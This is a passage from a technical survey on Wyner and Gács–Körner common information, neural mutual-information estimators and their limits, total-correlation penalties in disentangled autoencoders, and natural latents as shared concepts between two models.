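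The advantage of the Wyner VAE was clearer on images. One test paired handwritten digits with handwritten versions of the next digit. A penalty weight of 0.1 gave the best balance between fit and a small shared code. The generated digits varied more in style but showed the right number slightly less often. VCCA-private often generated the wrong number. In another test, the models generated faces from a list of 40 attributes. The Wyner VAE produced varied faces with the right attributes, whereas a standard conditional VAE often got the attributes wrong. In the main comparison, the evidence for the faces is a set of sample images.

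### The Gács–Körner version, and a borrowed name

Karakasis and Saad describe a VAE by Kleinman and colleagues that aims at Gács and Körner's quantity. Neural networks cannot easily satisfy the requirement that a function of X1 always equals a function of X2, so Kleinman and colleagues replace it with a condition on distributions:

maximize I(X1;Λ) subject to P(Λ|x1) = P(Λ|x2) for every pair (x1, x2) that can occur

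For discrete variables this gives the same answer as the original definition. All four pairs of values occur for the two coins, so Λ must have the same distribution for every value of either coin and therefore carries no information. The new form helps because a VAE can penalize the KL divergence between the two distributions during training. However, a penalty doesn't force the distributions to be equal. If the objective is I(X1;Λ) minus twice the average divergence, a code that loosely tracks the coins scores higher than one that carries no information, even though the coins' Gács–Körner common information is zero.

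Some other work uses the term "common information" more loosely. In *Neural Distributed Image Compression using Common Information*, Mital, Özyılkan and colleagues (2021) compress one image of a stereo pair when the receiver already has the other. The receiver computes a common information code from its own image and combines it with the compressed description of the missing one. On two sets of street scenes, this gave better reconstructions at low bit rates than an earlier method that also used the second image. The learned code mainly captured colours and textures.

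Mital and colleagues model the two images as independent given the common code, but they compute the code from only one image, which they acknowledge is generally not enough to determine it reliably. Their training loss weighs the code's bit rate against the quality of the reconstructed images, and they evaluate the method by image quality at a given bit rate.

### Whether the neural versions estimate the quantity

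The common information of the digit pairs is known, so they can be used to test an estimator. Each image determines its digit, and the images are independent given the digit, so K, I and C all equal log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, apart from a few illegible digits. For the five-valued label in the vector experiment, C is at most log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. Estimates of common information should be close to these values. Ryu and colleagues track the information in the shared code and show that the penalty limits it, but they choose the penalty's weight by how well the model generates new data.

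The Wyner VAE's objective could in principle give an upper bound on C. If the decoder's distribution matched the data exactly, the shared code would be a valid latent for Wyner's problem, and the penalty term would be at least I(X;Λ), which is at least C. With an imperfect fit, the shared code leaves some dependence in the real data, and the model's estimate of the information can be too high or too low (the next section discusses how reliable neural estimates are). The penalty makes this worse because it favors a smaller code over a better fit. The Wyner VAE is therefore best understood as a generative model that borrows Wyner's objective, and the same is true of the clustering networks. Huang and El Gamal's solvers for known distributions do approximate C, up to local optima and a small leftover dependence.

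Even a perfect estimate of C would not show that the latent is the variable that produced the data. For discrete observables, Karakasis and Saad give a condition, due to Joseph Kruskal, under which only one latent with k values can fit. For yes/no observables and a two-valued latent, a simple version requires three observables whose chance of "yes" differs between the latent's two values. The three coins that copy a hidden coin meet this condition, but two coins never do. The condition rules out only other latents with k values, while Wyner's problem covers latents of every size, so the unique fit may not be the latent with the least information about the observables.

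Searching for agreement between observables, as the Gács–Körner approach does, is riskier with finite data. Sufficiently flexible functions can map both observables in each of N training pairs to almost any chosen code, so they can agree perfectly on those pairs whatever the true distribution is. Karakasis and Saad show that canonical correlation analysis with a Gaussian kernel, a standard way to allow nonlinear functions, gives correlations of exactly 1 for any data set unless a penalty limits the functions. A VAE also has to reconstruct its data, which excludes many of these solutions, but agreement on the training pairs alone is still weak evidence of a common part.

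For data with nonlinear relations, Karakasis and Saad report that some recent guarantees that the common factor can be recovered rely on the conditional independence that Wyner required. Their open problems include weakening the conditions for such guarantees and separating the factor of interest from others that the observables share. If two microphones record a speaker in a room with a noisy fan, a latent that makes the recordings conditionally independent has to account for both the voice and the fan.

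## Neural estimates of dependence and why minimizing them misleads

Huang and El Gamal's solvers start from a table of probabilities, and CorEx fills in its smaller tables by counting. Neither approach works for raw images, because almost every image is unique. A neural encoder can still represent P(Λ|X), but training it by gradient descent requires an estimate of the residual dependence that changes smoothly with the encoder's parameters.

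The most popular of the older estimators, KSG (named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger), infers mutual information from the distances between neighbouring samples. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gradients of such estimators are hard to compute and that their estimates become unreliable in high dimensions. The methods below measure dependence itself, unlike the Wyner VAE's misfit penalty.

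### Lower bounds from a critic

Mutual information is D(P‖Q), where P is the joint distribution of two observables and Q is the product of their separate distributions. Samples from both are easy to get. Real pairs come from P, and matching each x1 with the x2 of another random sample gives pairs from Q. Donsker and Varadhan showed that for any bounded function T of a pair,

D(P‖Q) ≥ average of T under P − log₂(average of 2^T under Q)

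In *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) used a neural network to compute T and trained it to raise the right-hand side. They named the estimator MINE, and the network is now usually called a critic. If we multiply the probability of each pair under Q by 2^T and rescale the total to 1, the bound falls short by the KL divergence from P to this reweighted Q. The bound is exact only if T equals log₂(P/Q) plus a constant.

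For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, P/Q is 1.8 when they agree and 0.2 when they differ. A critic that outputs the logarithms of these ratios gives the true 0.531 bits, while one that outputs ½ and −½ gives 0.4 − 0.085 = 0.315 bits.

MINE's gradients are biased on small batches, because the logarithm of a batch average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias with a moving average over batches. The related NWJ bound (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan) avoids this bias because it has no logarithm, but for any fixed critic it is never higher than the Donsker–Varadhan bound.

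**InfoNCE**, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), turns estimation into a multiple-choice question. For each x1, the critic gives a positive score to N candidates for x2, one of which is the true partner. The estimate is the average of

log₂( score of the true partner / mean score of all N candidates )

The mean includes the partner's score, so the ratio cannot exceed N and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N. With 128 candidates, the cap is 7 bits.

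One can also train a classifier to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of both, the odds that a pair is real estimate P/Q, and the average log odds over real pairs estimate the mutual information. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, note that this training does not maximize a lower bound on the mutual information. The estimate can therefore be too high if the classifier is overconfident, unless one inserts the log odds into the Donsker–Varadhan formula as T. FactorVAE, covered in the next section, uses such a classifier.

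### An upper bound and its condition

CLUB approaches the true value from above:

average of log₂ P(x2|x1) over real pairs − the same average over shuffled pairs

An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the subtracted term is at most the average of log₂ P(x2), and the result is an upper bound on I(X1;X2). The bound can be very loose. For the two coins it is 1.268 bits, although their mutual information can't exceed 1 bit, the entropy of a single coin.

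P(x2|x1) is usually unknown, so Cheng and colleagues replace it with a trained model q. They acknowledge that the result may then no longer be an upper bound. It remains one if q is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the distribution of real pairs as to that of shuffled pairs. Otherwise, the error is smaller than the KL divergence from the true conditional distribution to q. If q assigns probability a to the coins agreeing, the formula yields 0.4 × log₂[a/(1 − a)] bits, which is below the true value when a is less than about 0.715.

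The table compares the methods on the two coins, whose true mutual information is 0.531 bits:

| Method | Critic, classifier or model | Estimate, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Donsker–Varadhan | Exact | 0.531 |
| Donsker–Varadhan | Outputs ½ and −½ | 0.315 |
| InfoNCE, 2 candidates | Exact | 0.266 |
| InfoNCE, 128 candidates | Exact | 0.527 |
| Average log odds | Odds of 3 if they agree, 1/9 if not | 1.109 |
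| Same odds in Donsker–Varadhan | As above | 0.472 |
| CLUB | Exact | 1.268 |
| CLUB | Model with 60% agreement | 0.234 |

### Why a low estimate proves little

A learner that minimizes dependence with MINE trains a critic to raise the estimate while training an encoder to lower it. Belghazi and colleagues present MINE as suitable for both minimization and maximization, but Cheng and colleagues argue that a lower bound doesn't fit minimization.

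The estimate equals the true dependence minus the dependence that the critic fails to detect. The encoder can therefore lower the estimate either by removing dependence or by changing it into a form that the critic misses, and the gradient does not distinguish between the two. Maximizing the estimate avoids this problem because a high value on new data shows that at least that much dependence exists, up to sampling error.

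In an extreme example, the observables are three independent fair coins. They have no dependence to explain, so a constant latent has zero mediation error. Now let Λ record whether the number of heads is odd. Given Λ, the coins depend on each other as in the XOR triple, so TC(X|Λ) is 1 bit. Suppose the critic T can only add up functions of two coins at a time, with Λ as an extra input. Given Λ, each pair of coins is still independent, so T has the same average under P and Q, and the Donsker–Varadhan estimate is at most zero. A learner that also rewards information about the data, as autoencoders do, would choose this latent over the constant, because it adds 1 bit of information without raising the estimated dependence.

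Neural critics are not limited to pairs, but their estimates can change even if the dependence stays the same. In *Beyond Normal*, Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) took normally distributed data and rotated each point about the origin by an angle proportional to its squared distance from the origin. This spiral is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information unchanged. With 10,000 samples, neural estimators were accurate up to about 5 nats on the original data but became inaccurate at 2 nats after the rotation. If the critic takes Λ as an input, an encoder can twist Λ in the same way and lower the estimate without removing any dependence.

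CLUB has a similar weakness when q lags behind the encoder. If q was fitted when two variables agreed 60% of the time, and changes to the encoder have since raised this to 90%, CLUB estimates their mutual information at 0.234 bits when the true value is 0.531. An upper bound that relies on an auxiliary model prevents such underestimates only while that model is accurate.

A more powerful critic reduces the shortfall but can make the estimate less reliable. *Reducing the Variance of Variational Estimates of Mutual Information* (2020) attributes unstable estimates to critics of unlimited complexity. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) explains that a richer class of critics approximates the best function more closely, but that function is harder to learn from a finite sample. On its own training data, a very flexible critic can output a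 large number for every real pair and zero for every shuffled pair. The estimate then equals that large number, even if the variables are independent.

### Extending the estimates to total correlation

Total correlation is also a KL divergence, so the same critic works with all the observables as its input. To sample from Q, one shuffles each observable separately across the data set. Residual dependence is harder to estimate, because sampling from Q then means drawing each observable independently from its distribution given Λ. If Λ has two values, one can shuffle each observable among the samples that share a value of Λ, but if Λ is continuous, usually no two samples share a value.

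*Removing Biases from Molecular Representations via Information Maximization* (2023) derives a lower bound on the conditional mutual information of two learned representations given the experimental batch. The bound combines a critic with models that predict the batch from the representations, and it holds for any critic and any such models. Because it is only a lower bound, minimizing it has the same problem as minimizing MINE.

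The identity for the drop in total correlation suggests a safer arrangement:

TC(X|Λ) = TC(X) − Σ I(Xi;Λ) + I(X;Λ)

A learner can ignore TC(X), which is fixed. The terms I(Xi;Λ) are subtracted, so replacing them with lower bounds can only raise the total. I(X;Λ), which is added, needs an upper bound. The encoder defines P(Λ|X) exactly, so the learner can use the same kind of bound as the Wyner VAE, the average of log₂[P(Λ|X)/R(Λ)], where R is any guess at the overall distribution of Λ. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) similarly notes that only the marginal has to be learned if the conditional distribution is known.

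Every source of error in this arrangement except sampling makes the residual dependence look larger. For the "both heads" latent, if R is a fair coin and the critics are exact, the total is 0.014 bits, compared with a true mediation error of 0.007. If the critics detect only 0.70 of the 0.758 bits that each coin carries about the latent, the total is 0.131 bits. A weak critic can still bias the search toward latents whose relation to the observables it can easily detect. If a deterministic encoder produces a continuous latent, I(X;Λ) is infinite, so the encoder must add noise.

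### Large dependence and dependence near zero

In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved that a lower bound on mutual information that is reliable for every distribution can grow at most logarithmically with the number of samples. Suppose a method computes a number from N samples that, for any distribution, is below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Then for N ≥ 50, the number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%, whatever the distribution. For 10,000 samples, this limit is 23.4 nats, or 34 bits.

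They prove a tighter limit of ln N for KL divergence. Suppose a method is given P exactly and N samples from Q. Replace Q with a mixture in which a share 1/N of the samples come from P. The KL divergence from P to this mixture is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, all N samples from the mixture come from Q, which makes them indistinguishable from samples of Q alone. A method that is reliable for the mixture therefore cannot often return more than ln N for Q.

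This result contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper about how many samples the estimator needs. McAllester and Stratos traced the conflict to a mistake in the theorem's proof. The proof applies an inequality for bounded variables to the exponential of the critic's output, but uses the range of the output itself. With the correct range, the number of samples grows exponentially with the size of the critic's largest output.

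Song and Ermon found a related limit for NWJ. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of the estimate is at least

(e^I − 1) / n

where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. With n = 128, the standard deviation is at least 1.07 nats when I is 5 nats. MINE has the same limit for large n. InfoNCE varies less but has its cap, so with 128 candidates a value close to 7 bits could mean 7 bits or 700.

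These ceilings matter for TC(X), and for I(X;Λ) when a latent records hundreds of bits about an image. The residual dependence given a good latent should be far below them. When dependence is near zero, the main errors are the critic's shortfall and sampling noise. If the true value is 0.05 nats, the formula gives a standard deviation of at least 0.02 nats for one batch of 128 and at least 0.002 nats for 10,000 held-out pairs.

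Proving from a sample that dependence is small requires some assumption about the distribution. Suppose two files are independent except that, one time in 100,000, both contain the same random million-bit message. Their mutual information is at least 10 bits, but about 90% of the time, a sample of 10,000 pairs would include no shared message.

### Tests with known answers

When the true value is unknown, one can still check whether an estimator respects the basic properties of mutual information. Song and Ermon ran three such tests on pairs consisting of an image and its top rows, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

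1. If no rows are visible, the two variables are independent and the estimate should be zero. It should not fall as more rows are added. All the critic-based methods passed, but a method that fits a generative model to the data did not give zero.
2. Adding a second copy of the image on one side, and fewer of its rows on the other, should not change the estimate. MINE did poorly on the digits and the generative method did poorly on the photographs.
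3. Two unrelated images with their top rows should give twice the estimate for one image. The generative method passed almost perfectly. For the critic-based methods, the ratio approached 1 instead of 2 unless only a few rows were visible.

No method passed all three tests. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits the critic's outputs before averaging their exponentials. On normally distributed data, its variance was sometimes almost a hundred times lower than NWJ's at similar bias, but SMILE also failed the third test.

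Czyż and colleagues compared nine estimators on 40 tasks with known mutual information of at most 2 nats. Most estimators did well on normally distributed data, and a simple method based on canonical correlations did best. The researchers concluded that testing only on normal data gives overly optimistic results. Heavy-tailed Student distributions were hard for every method.

Sparse dependence was also difficult to estimate. When only two pairs of variables were related, KSG found about 70% of the true value with five variables on each side, but only 10% with 25 on each side. Neural estimators did better on this task, but they too missed information when it was spread over ten pairs. *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information Profiles* (2023), a follow-up, tested six estimators with 5,000 samples on a case with two related pairs among 25, where the true value was 1.02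 nats. One estimator gave 1.08, and the other five gave between 0.18 and 0.79. Someone searching for a latent could easily mistake an estimate of 0.18 for success.

Newer work has improved the estimates without removing these problems. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, paired real images so that the only dependence between them was in their class labels, which fixed the true value. They also tested diffusion-based estimators (MINDE), which learn how data change as noise is gradually added. The table gives the errors in nats:

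| | Raw digit images, true value 0 | Raw digit images, true value 0.5 | Photo features, true value 0 | Photo features, true value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NWJ | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| MINDE-C | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| MINDE-J | Unstable | Unstable | 4.06 | 4.10 |
| KSG | Too slow | Too slow | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WKL (nearest neighbours) | Too slow | Too slow | 0.00 | 0.50 |

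We can conclude little from the zeros in the first and third columns alone. WKL has no error on independent photo features, but on dependent ones its error equals the true value at every level tested, from 0.5 to 2.3 nats, almost certainly because it always returned zero.

For the photographs, a separate network first compressed each image to 16 numbers, which made MINE and NWJ nearly exact. Foresti and colleagues recommend such compression even for neural estimators. Compression suits this test because the class label carries all the dependence. Someone measuring an unknown residual dependence does not know which features to keep, and any dependence lost in compression lowers the estimate.

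*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports reliable neural estimates up to about 10 bits when the dependence lies in a few underlying dimensions, the critic is expressive enough, and there is enough data to resolve the dependence in those dimensions. The paper still recommends careful diagnostics and some scepticism. The first condition is doubtful for residual dependence, because once a latent accounts for the main shared factors, what remains may be spread thinly over many observables.

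Two other recent estimators do not change this conclusion. *NMINE* (2026) is more accurate than a KSG-based method, but the evidence comes from normally distributed data with one to eight dimensions. *ML-PWS* (2025), built for time series, also computes a Donsker–Varadhan lower bound.

### Checking a learned latent

The most direct way to check a low dependence estimate is to freeze the encoder and train a new critic from scratch, preferably a larger one. The new critic should be evaluated on held-out data, because its estimate on the training data can be far too high. If the critic used during training gave 0.01 bits and the new one gives 0.3 on held-out data, the encoder had left dependence that the old critic did not detect.

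It helps to use several estimators that fail in different ways. Among valid lower bounds on held-out data, the highest is the most informative, and a low value from one estimator does not invalidate a high value from another. Picking the best of many critics requires a third data split for the final score, since the highest of several noisy values tends to be too high.

One can also test the estimator by adding a known amount of dependence to the data. For example, each toss of the two coins that agree 90% of the time can be replaced with a random image of a handwritten 0 or 1, matching the result. The two images then share 0.531 bits if the digits are legible. Adding this pair to the data, independently of everything else, should raise the estimated total correlation by 0.531 bits. An estimator that misses an amount this large cannot support a claim that the residual dependence is 0.05 bits.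 As a control, a pair made from independent tosses should add nothing.

For normally distributed variables, the determinant formula gives the exact total correlation. Applying the spiral to such data makes a harder test with the same total correlation.

The formula is also a useful estimator. If the data are roughly normal, one can subtract each observable's best linear prediction from Λ and compute the total correlation of the residuals from their correlation matrix. Foresti and colleagues show that, for two variables with correlation ρ, an error in the correlation changes the mutual information by about ρ/(1 − ρ²) times that error. This factor is very large for ρ close to 1 but small near zero. At ρ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the correlation changes the mutual information by only about 0.001 nats. If a critic gives a clearly lower value than the formula on roughly normal data, it has missed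 dependence that the correlation matrix can detect.

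## Total-correlation penalties in disentangled autoencoders

In 2018, several groups added the total correlation among the latents, rather than among the observables, to the training loss of neural networks that model images. They wanted a **disentangled** representation, in which each latent corresponds to one factor that varies in the data, such as an object's position or size.

If Λ consists of several coordinates Λ1, …, Λm, then TC(Λ) is the dependence among those coordinates, and TC(X|Λ) is the residual dependence among the observables. For the two coins that agree 90% of the time, the two quantities vary separately:

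| Coordinates of Λ | TC(Λ), bits | TC(X\|Λ), bits | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Whether the coins agree | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 |
| X1 and whether the coins agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A constant has no dependence among its coordinates but explains nothing. Suppose instead that the latents are two personality traits, extraversion and agreeableness, with a correlation of 0.5, and that each trait has two questionnaire items with loadings of 0.8. These are the numbers from the earlier four-leaf tree, so the traits remove all 0.879 bits of dependence among the items, but TC(Λ) is 0.208 bits.

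The sum and difference of the two traits also describe the same people, and they are independent if the traits are normally distributed. Neither description leaves any residual dependence, but only the sum and difference have TC(Λ) = 0. However, every item loads on both of these latents (0.69 on the sum and 0.4 or −0.4 on the difference), so a penalty on TC(Λ) favours latents that are harder to interpret here.

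### Independent component analysis and CorEx

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for a linear transformation of the data whose outputs are as independent as possible. In Ver Steeg's comparison, ICA minimizes TC(Λ), common information minimizes TC(X|Λ), and one layer of CorEx minimizes their sum.

Standard ICA requires an invertible transformation because a constant would otherwise minimize its objective. The outputs then determine the data, so TC(X|Λ) is zero. The pair "X1 and whether the coins agree" is a nonlinear version of such a solution. It splits the data into independent parts. The part that records agreement explains no dependence, so it is noise under CorEx's objective, and the hidden coin leaves it out.

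When the true factors are correlated, ICA has to replace them with something else, and Ver Steeg and Galstyan gave this as the reason for its errors on the personality survey. CorEx can keep correlated latents and pass their dependence to the next layer. The one-layer sum still penalizes that dependence, with a penalty of 0.208 bits for the two traits and zero for their sum and difference.

### The autoencoder's loss

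The image models are variational autoencoders (VAEs), the encoder–decoder pairs introduced with Wyner's common information. The method comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. For each data point x, the loss is

average of −log P(x|Λ) + D( Q(Λ|x) ‖ P(Λ) )

where Q(Λ|x) is the encoder's distribution, P(x|Λ) is the decoder's and P(Λ) is the prior, usually independent standard normal variables. The first term is the reconstruction error. The KL term charges for codes that differ from the prior. The loss is an upper bound on −log P(x) under the model, so lowering it tends to raise the likelihood of the data.

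Higgins et al. (2017), in *Beta-VAE*, multiplied the KL term by a weight β greater than 1 and found that individual latents became easier to interpret. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) attributes this effect to the fact that the latents can carry less information.

A more detailed explanation comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. They insert Q(Λ), the distribution of codes over the whole data set, and the product of its marginals into the logarithm of Q(Λ|x)/P(Λ). If the prior treats the coordinates as independent, the average KL term splits into three parts:

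**average D( Q(Λ|x) ‖ P(Λ) ) = I(X;Λ) + TC(Λ) + Σ D( Q(Λj) ‖ P(Λj) )**

The last part measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from its prior. Take two yes/no latents whose prior is a pair of independent fair coins, and let them encode our two coins. Both of these codes allow perfect reconstruction:

| Bits | X1 and X2 | X1 and whether the coins agree |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Λ) | 1.469 | 1.469 |
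| TC(Λ) | 0.531 | 0 |
| Distance from the prior | 0 | 0.531 |
| Average KL term | 2 | 2 |

The β-VAE multiplies all three parts by the same β, so the two codes have the same loss. The independent code can have a lower loss only if TC(Λ) is weighted separately.

### Two ways to penalize TC(Λ)

In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih (2018) add γ × TC(Λ) to the ordinary VAE loss and call the model FactorVAE. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues multiplies only the TC(Λ) part by β, which gives the same loss when β = 1 + γ. Computing Q(Λ) exactly for even one code requires a pass through all the data, so both methods estimate TC(Λ), but they do it differently.

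FactorVAE estimates TC(Λ) from a classifier's log odds, as in the previous section. Here the classifier compares real codes with codes made by shuffling each latent separately across a batch. The estimate was consistently too low, but the true value still fell during training, and fell further with a larger γ.

The β-TCVAE estimates Q(Λ) at each code from the images in the batch, so it needs no second network. A simple batch average would usually be far too small, because the image that produced the code contributes most of Q(Λ) and is unlikely to be in a random batch. Chen and colleagues therefore always include that image and reweight the sum, although the estimate is still biased.

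Kim and Mnih point out that low total correlation is not enough for disentangling. If the encoder ignores the image and returns the prior, TC(Λ) is zero. It is also zero if only one latent carries information, however many factors that latent mixes. The reconstruction error has to prevent such solutions.

### What a pixel-by-pixel decoder assumes

Most of these decoders output a separate distribution for each pixel, so that P(x|Λ) = P(x1|Λ) × … × P(xn|Λ). Pixels in generated images are therefore exactly independent given Λ, but pixels in real images need not be. Their residual dependence is determined by the joint distribution of the data and the encoder's code, P(X) Q(Λ|X). With a constant code, for example, our two coins are independent under the model, but the actual coins still have 0.531 bits of mutual information.

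Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, connect the two distributions. They start from the one-layer CorEx objective, Σ I(Xi;Λ) − Σ I(Λj;X), which falls short of TC(X) by TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ). They then replace both sums with bounds that a network can compute:

- For I(Xi;Λ) they need a lower bound, so they use H(Xi) plus the average of log P(xi|Λ), where P is any decoder.
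- For I(Λj;X) they use the upper bound from the previous section, which needs only a guess at the distribution of Λj.

If the marginal distribution of the latents is approximated by a standard normal, the lower bound on the CorEx objective equals the VAE objective plus Σ H(Xi), which does not depend on the network. VAE training therefore maximizes this bound. The derivation requires a decoder that factorizes over the pixels.

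Keeping the terms that the bounds drop gives an exact formula for the average VAE loss:

**loss = H(X) + TC(X|Λ) + TC(Λ) + decoder error + prior error**

The decoder error is the sum over pixels of the KL divergence from each pixel's true distribution given Λ to the decoder's distribution. The prior error is the last term in Chen and colleagues' decomposition. Every term after H(X) is zero or positive, so training lowers the residual dependence, but it can accept more of it to reduce the other terms. H(X) is unknown for images, so we cannot tell from the loss alone how much residual dependence remains.

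FactorVAE only increases the weight on TC(Λ), while the β-VAE also adds an information penalty, (β − 1) × I(X;Λ). With one latent, an ideal decoder and an ideal prior, the β-VAE makes the same trade-off as Huang and El Gamal's bipartite solver, with a weight of 1/(β − 1) on residual dependence. On the two coins, the best latent therefore carries no information once β reaches 1.8. FactorVAE's loss still allows the latent to be the hidden coin at any γ, because a single latent has TC(Λ) = 0.

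Larger values of β work on images because many pixels reveal the same factor. If n observables are copies of one bit, recording the bit adds a penalty of β − 1 bits and removes n − 1 bits of dependence, so it lowers the loss whenever β is below n. Factors that affect few pixels are the first to disappear as β rises.

A more powerful decoder can predict each pixel from the previous pixels as well as from Λ. The loss then no longer includes TC(X|Λ), and Gao and colleagues note that such models tend to ignore their latents.

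Gao and colleagues also use the CorEx form to change the loss. On photographs of celebrities, they halved the KL weight for five of 2,048 latents. These five became the most informative about the images and corresponded to skin colour, viewing angle, smile, amount of hair and lighting. The most informative latents of an ordinary VAE mixed such features, for instance skin colour with hair. The evidence is generated pictures from one trained model of each kind, so we cannot tell how often the method would succeed.

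### First results

Kim and Mnih tested FactorVAE on 737,280 synthetic images of two-dimensional objects that vary in shape, size, orientation and position. To score a model, they fixed one factor, varied the others and recorded which latent varied least. The score is how accurately that latent identifies the fixed factor. Averaged over ten random seeds, the best FactorVAE setting (γ = 40) scored about 0.82 and the best β-VAE setting (β = 4) about 0.73, at similar reconstruction error. Neither method captured shape reliably.

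Chen and colleagues introduced another score, the **mutual information gap**. For each true factor, it is the difference in mutual information between the two latents most informative about that factor, divided by the factor's entropy. If two latents each contain an equal mixture of two factors, the gap is zero. The β-TCVAE had the highest median gap on the shapes and on synthetic faces, although about half of its runs could still do poorly. Across settings of β, models with lower TC(Λ) had larger gaps.

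### The impossibility result

These scores require images whose true factors are known. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that disentangling is impossible without such knowledge or some other assumption about the models and the data.

Suppose the true factors are two independent standard normal variables, A and B. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables, and each depends equally on A and B. A decoder that first converts them back to A and B generates the same images. We therefore cannot identify the true pair from images alone, and TC(Λ) is zero for both pairs. Locatello and colleagues construct infinitely many such replacements for any independent factors with a probability density, including uniformly distributed ones. Their theorem does not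 cover correlated factors, although they expect a similar result.

A method's design can still favor one solution. In the personality example, a VAE whose encoder adds separate noise to each latent fits the sum and difference of the traits exactly. Rotating these two latents by 45 degrees, and the decoder to match, raises the loss by about 0.12 bits per person. The design thus selects the sum and difference rather than the two traits.

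### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also trained six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven data sets of synthetic or simple images. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each method on each data set, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had ten latents and the same network architecture.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a good seed and a bad penalty strength often beat a run with a bad seed and a good strength, and no method was consistently best. The comparison covers only the six strengths chosen in advance, so a method could have done better at other strengths.

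Choosing a good model without labels also failed. Reconstruction error and estimated TC(Λ) had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. Settings chosen with labels beat or matched a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same data set and score, 59.3% on a different data set, and 54.9% when the score changed too. Chance would give about 50%. Higgins et al. suggested tuning β with a few labels or by looking at the generated images, both of which use outside knowledge.

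The penalties reduced TC(Λ) for codes sampled from the encoder. But researchers usually take the encoder's mean as the representation, and for most methods the total correlation of the means rose with the penalty. The encoder's noise can hide dependence between the means. If two latents have identical means with variance 0.1, and each adds independent noise with variance 0.9, their samples have a correlation of only 0.1 and share 0.007 bits of information, even though one mean determines the other.

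Locatello and colleagues found no reliable evidence that higher disentanglement scores let a classifier learn from fewer examples. They caution that few of their models were well disentangled, so the test provides little evidence about what a truly disentangled representation would do. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that different scores sometimes identify different models as disentangled.

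### Correlated factors and later variants

Real factors are often correlated. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of correlation on synthetic faces that varied only in two pose angles, using four joint distributions of the angles, one of them correlated. The β-TCVAE did better than the β-VAE in all four cases, but a disentangled model was less likely when some poses were more common than others. The test was mild, since every pose occurred and the most common was only four times as likely as the rarest.

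When the true factors are more strongly correlated, the penalty conflicts directly with them. With γ = 40, FactorVAE's loss would include a penalty of about 8.5 bits per person for the two traits with a correlation of 0.5, but none for their sum and difference. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentangling suits synthetic data with independent factors better than most realistic data.

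*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) extends the total-correlation penalty to discrete latents by applying FactorVAE's classifier to them. Discrete latents suit factors such as shape better than normally distributed ones do.

*Disentangling Granularity* (2025) groups the latents into pairs and splits TC(Λ) into the mutual information within the pairs and the total correlation between the pairs, then repeats the split on the second part. For four copies of one fair bit, the 3 bits of total correlation become 1 bit within each of two pairs and 1 bit between them. A loss can weight these parts separately, but they all measure dependence among the latents, so penalizing them still conflicts with correlated factors.

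## Natural latents: mediation together with redundancy

The impossibility result for disentangling shows that two models can fit the same images equally well and still use different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask which latents avoid this problem. In their setup, Alice and Bob have each learned a probability model of the same environment. The models assign the same probabilities to the observables, and each contains a latent that makes the observables conditionally independent, but the latents may differ. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

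Alice could be a person and Bob an AI system, or Alice could be a physicist and Bob a successor with a better theory. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that theories with identical predictions can have entirely different contents. But in practice, concepts often match. A small child can learn a new word from a few examples, so she must have narrowed down its possible meanings before she heard it.

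Wentworth and Lorell answer that Alice's latent must have both low mediation error and low redundancy error. They call such a variable a **natural latent**.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Their main theorem concerns two latents over the same observables. Λ makes X1 and X2 nearly independent, with mediation error m. One can nearly determine the other latent, Λ′, from either observable, with deterministic redundancy errors r1 = H(Λ′|X1) and r2 = H(Λ′|X2). Then

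**H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + r1 + r2**

Whatever X1 and X2 have in common must be in Λ, and Λ′ is something they have in common, so Λ must contain Λ′. The proof takes two steps:

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X1 would remove and the part it would not: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1,Λ). The second term is at most r1.
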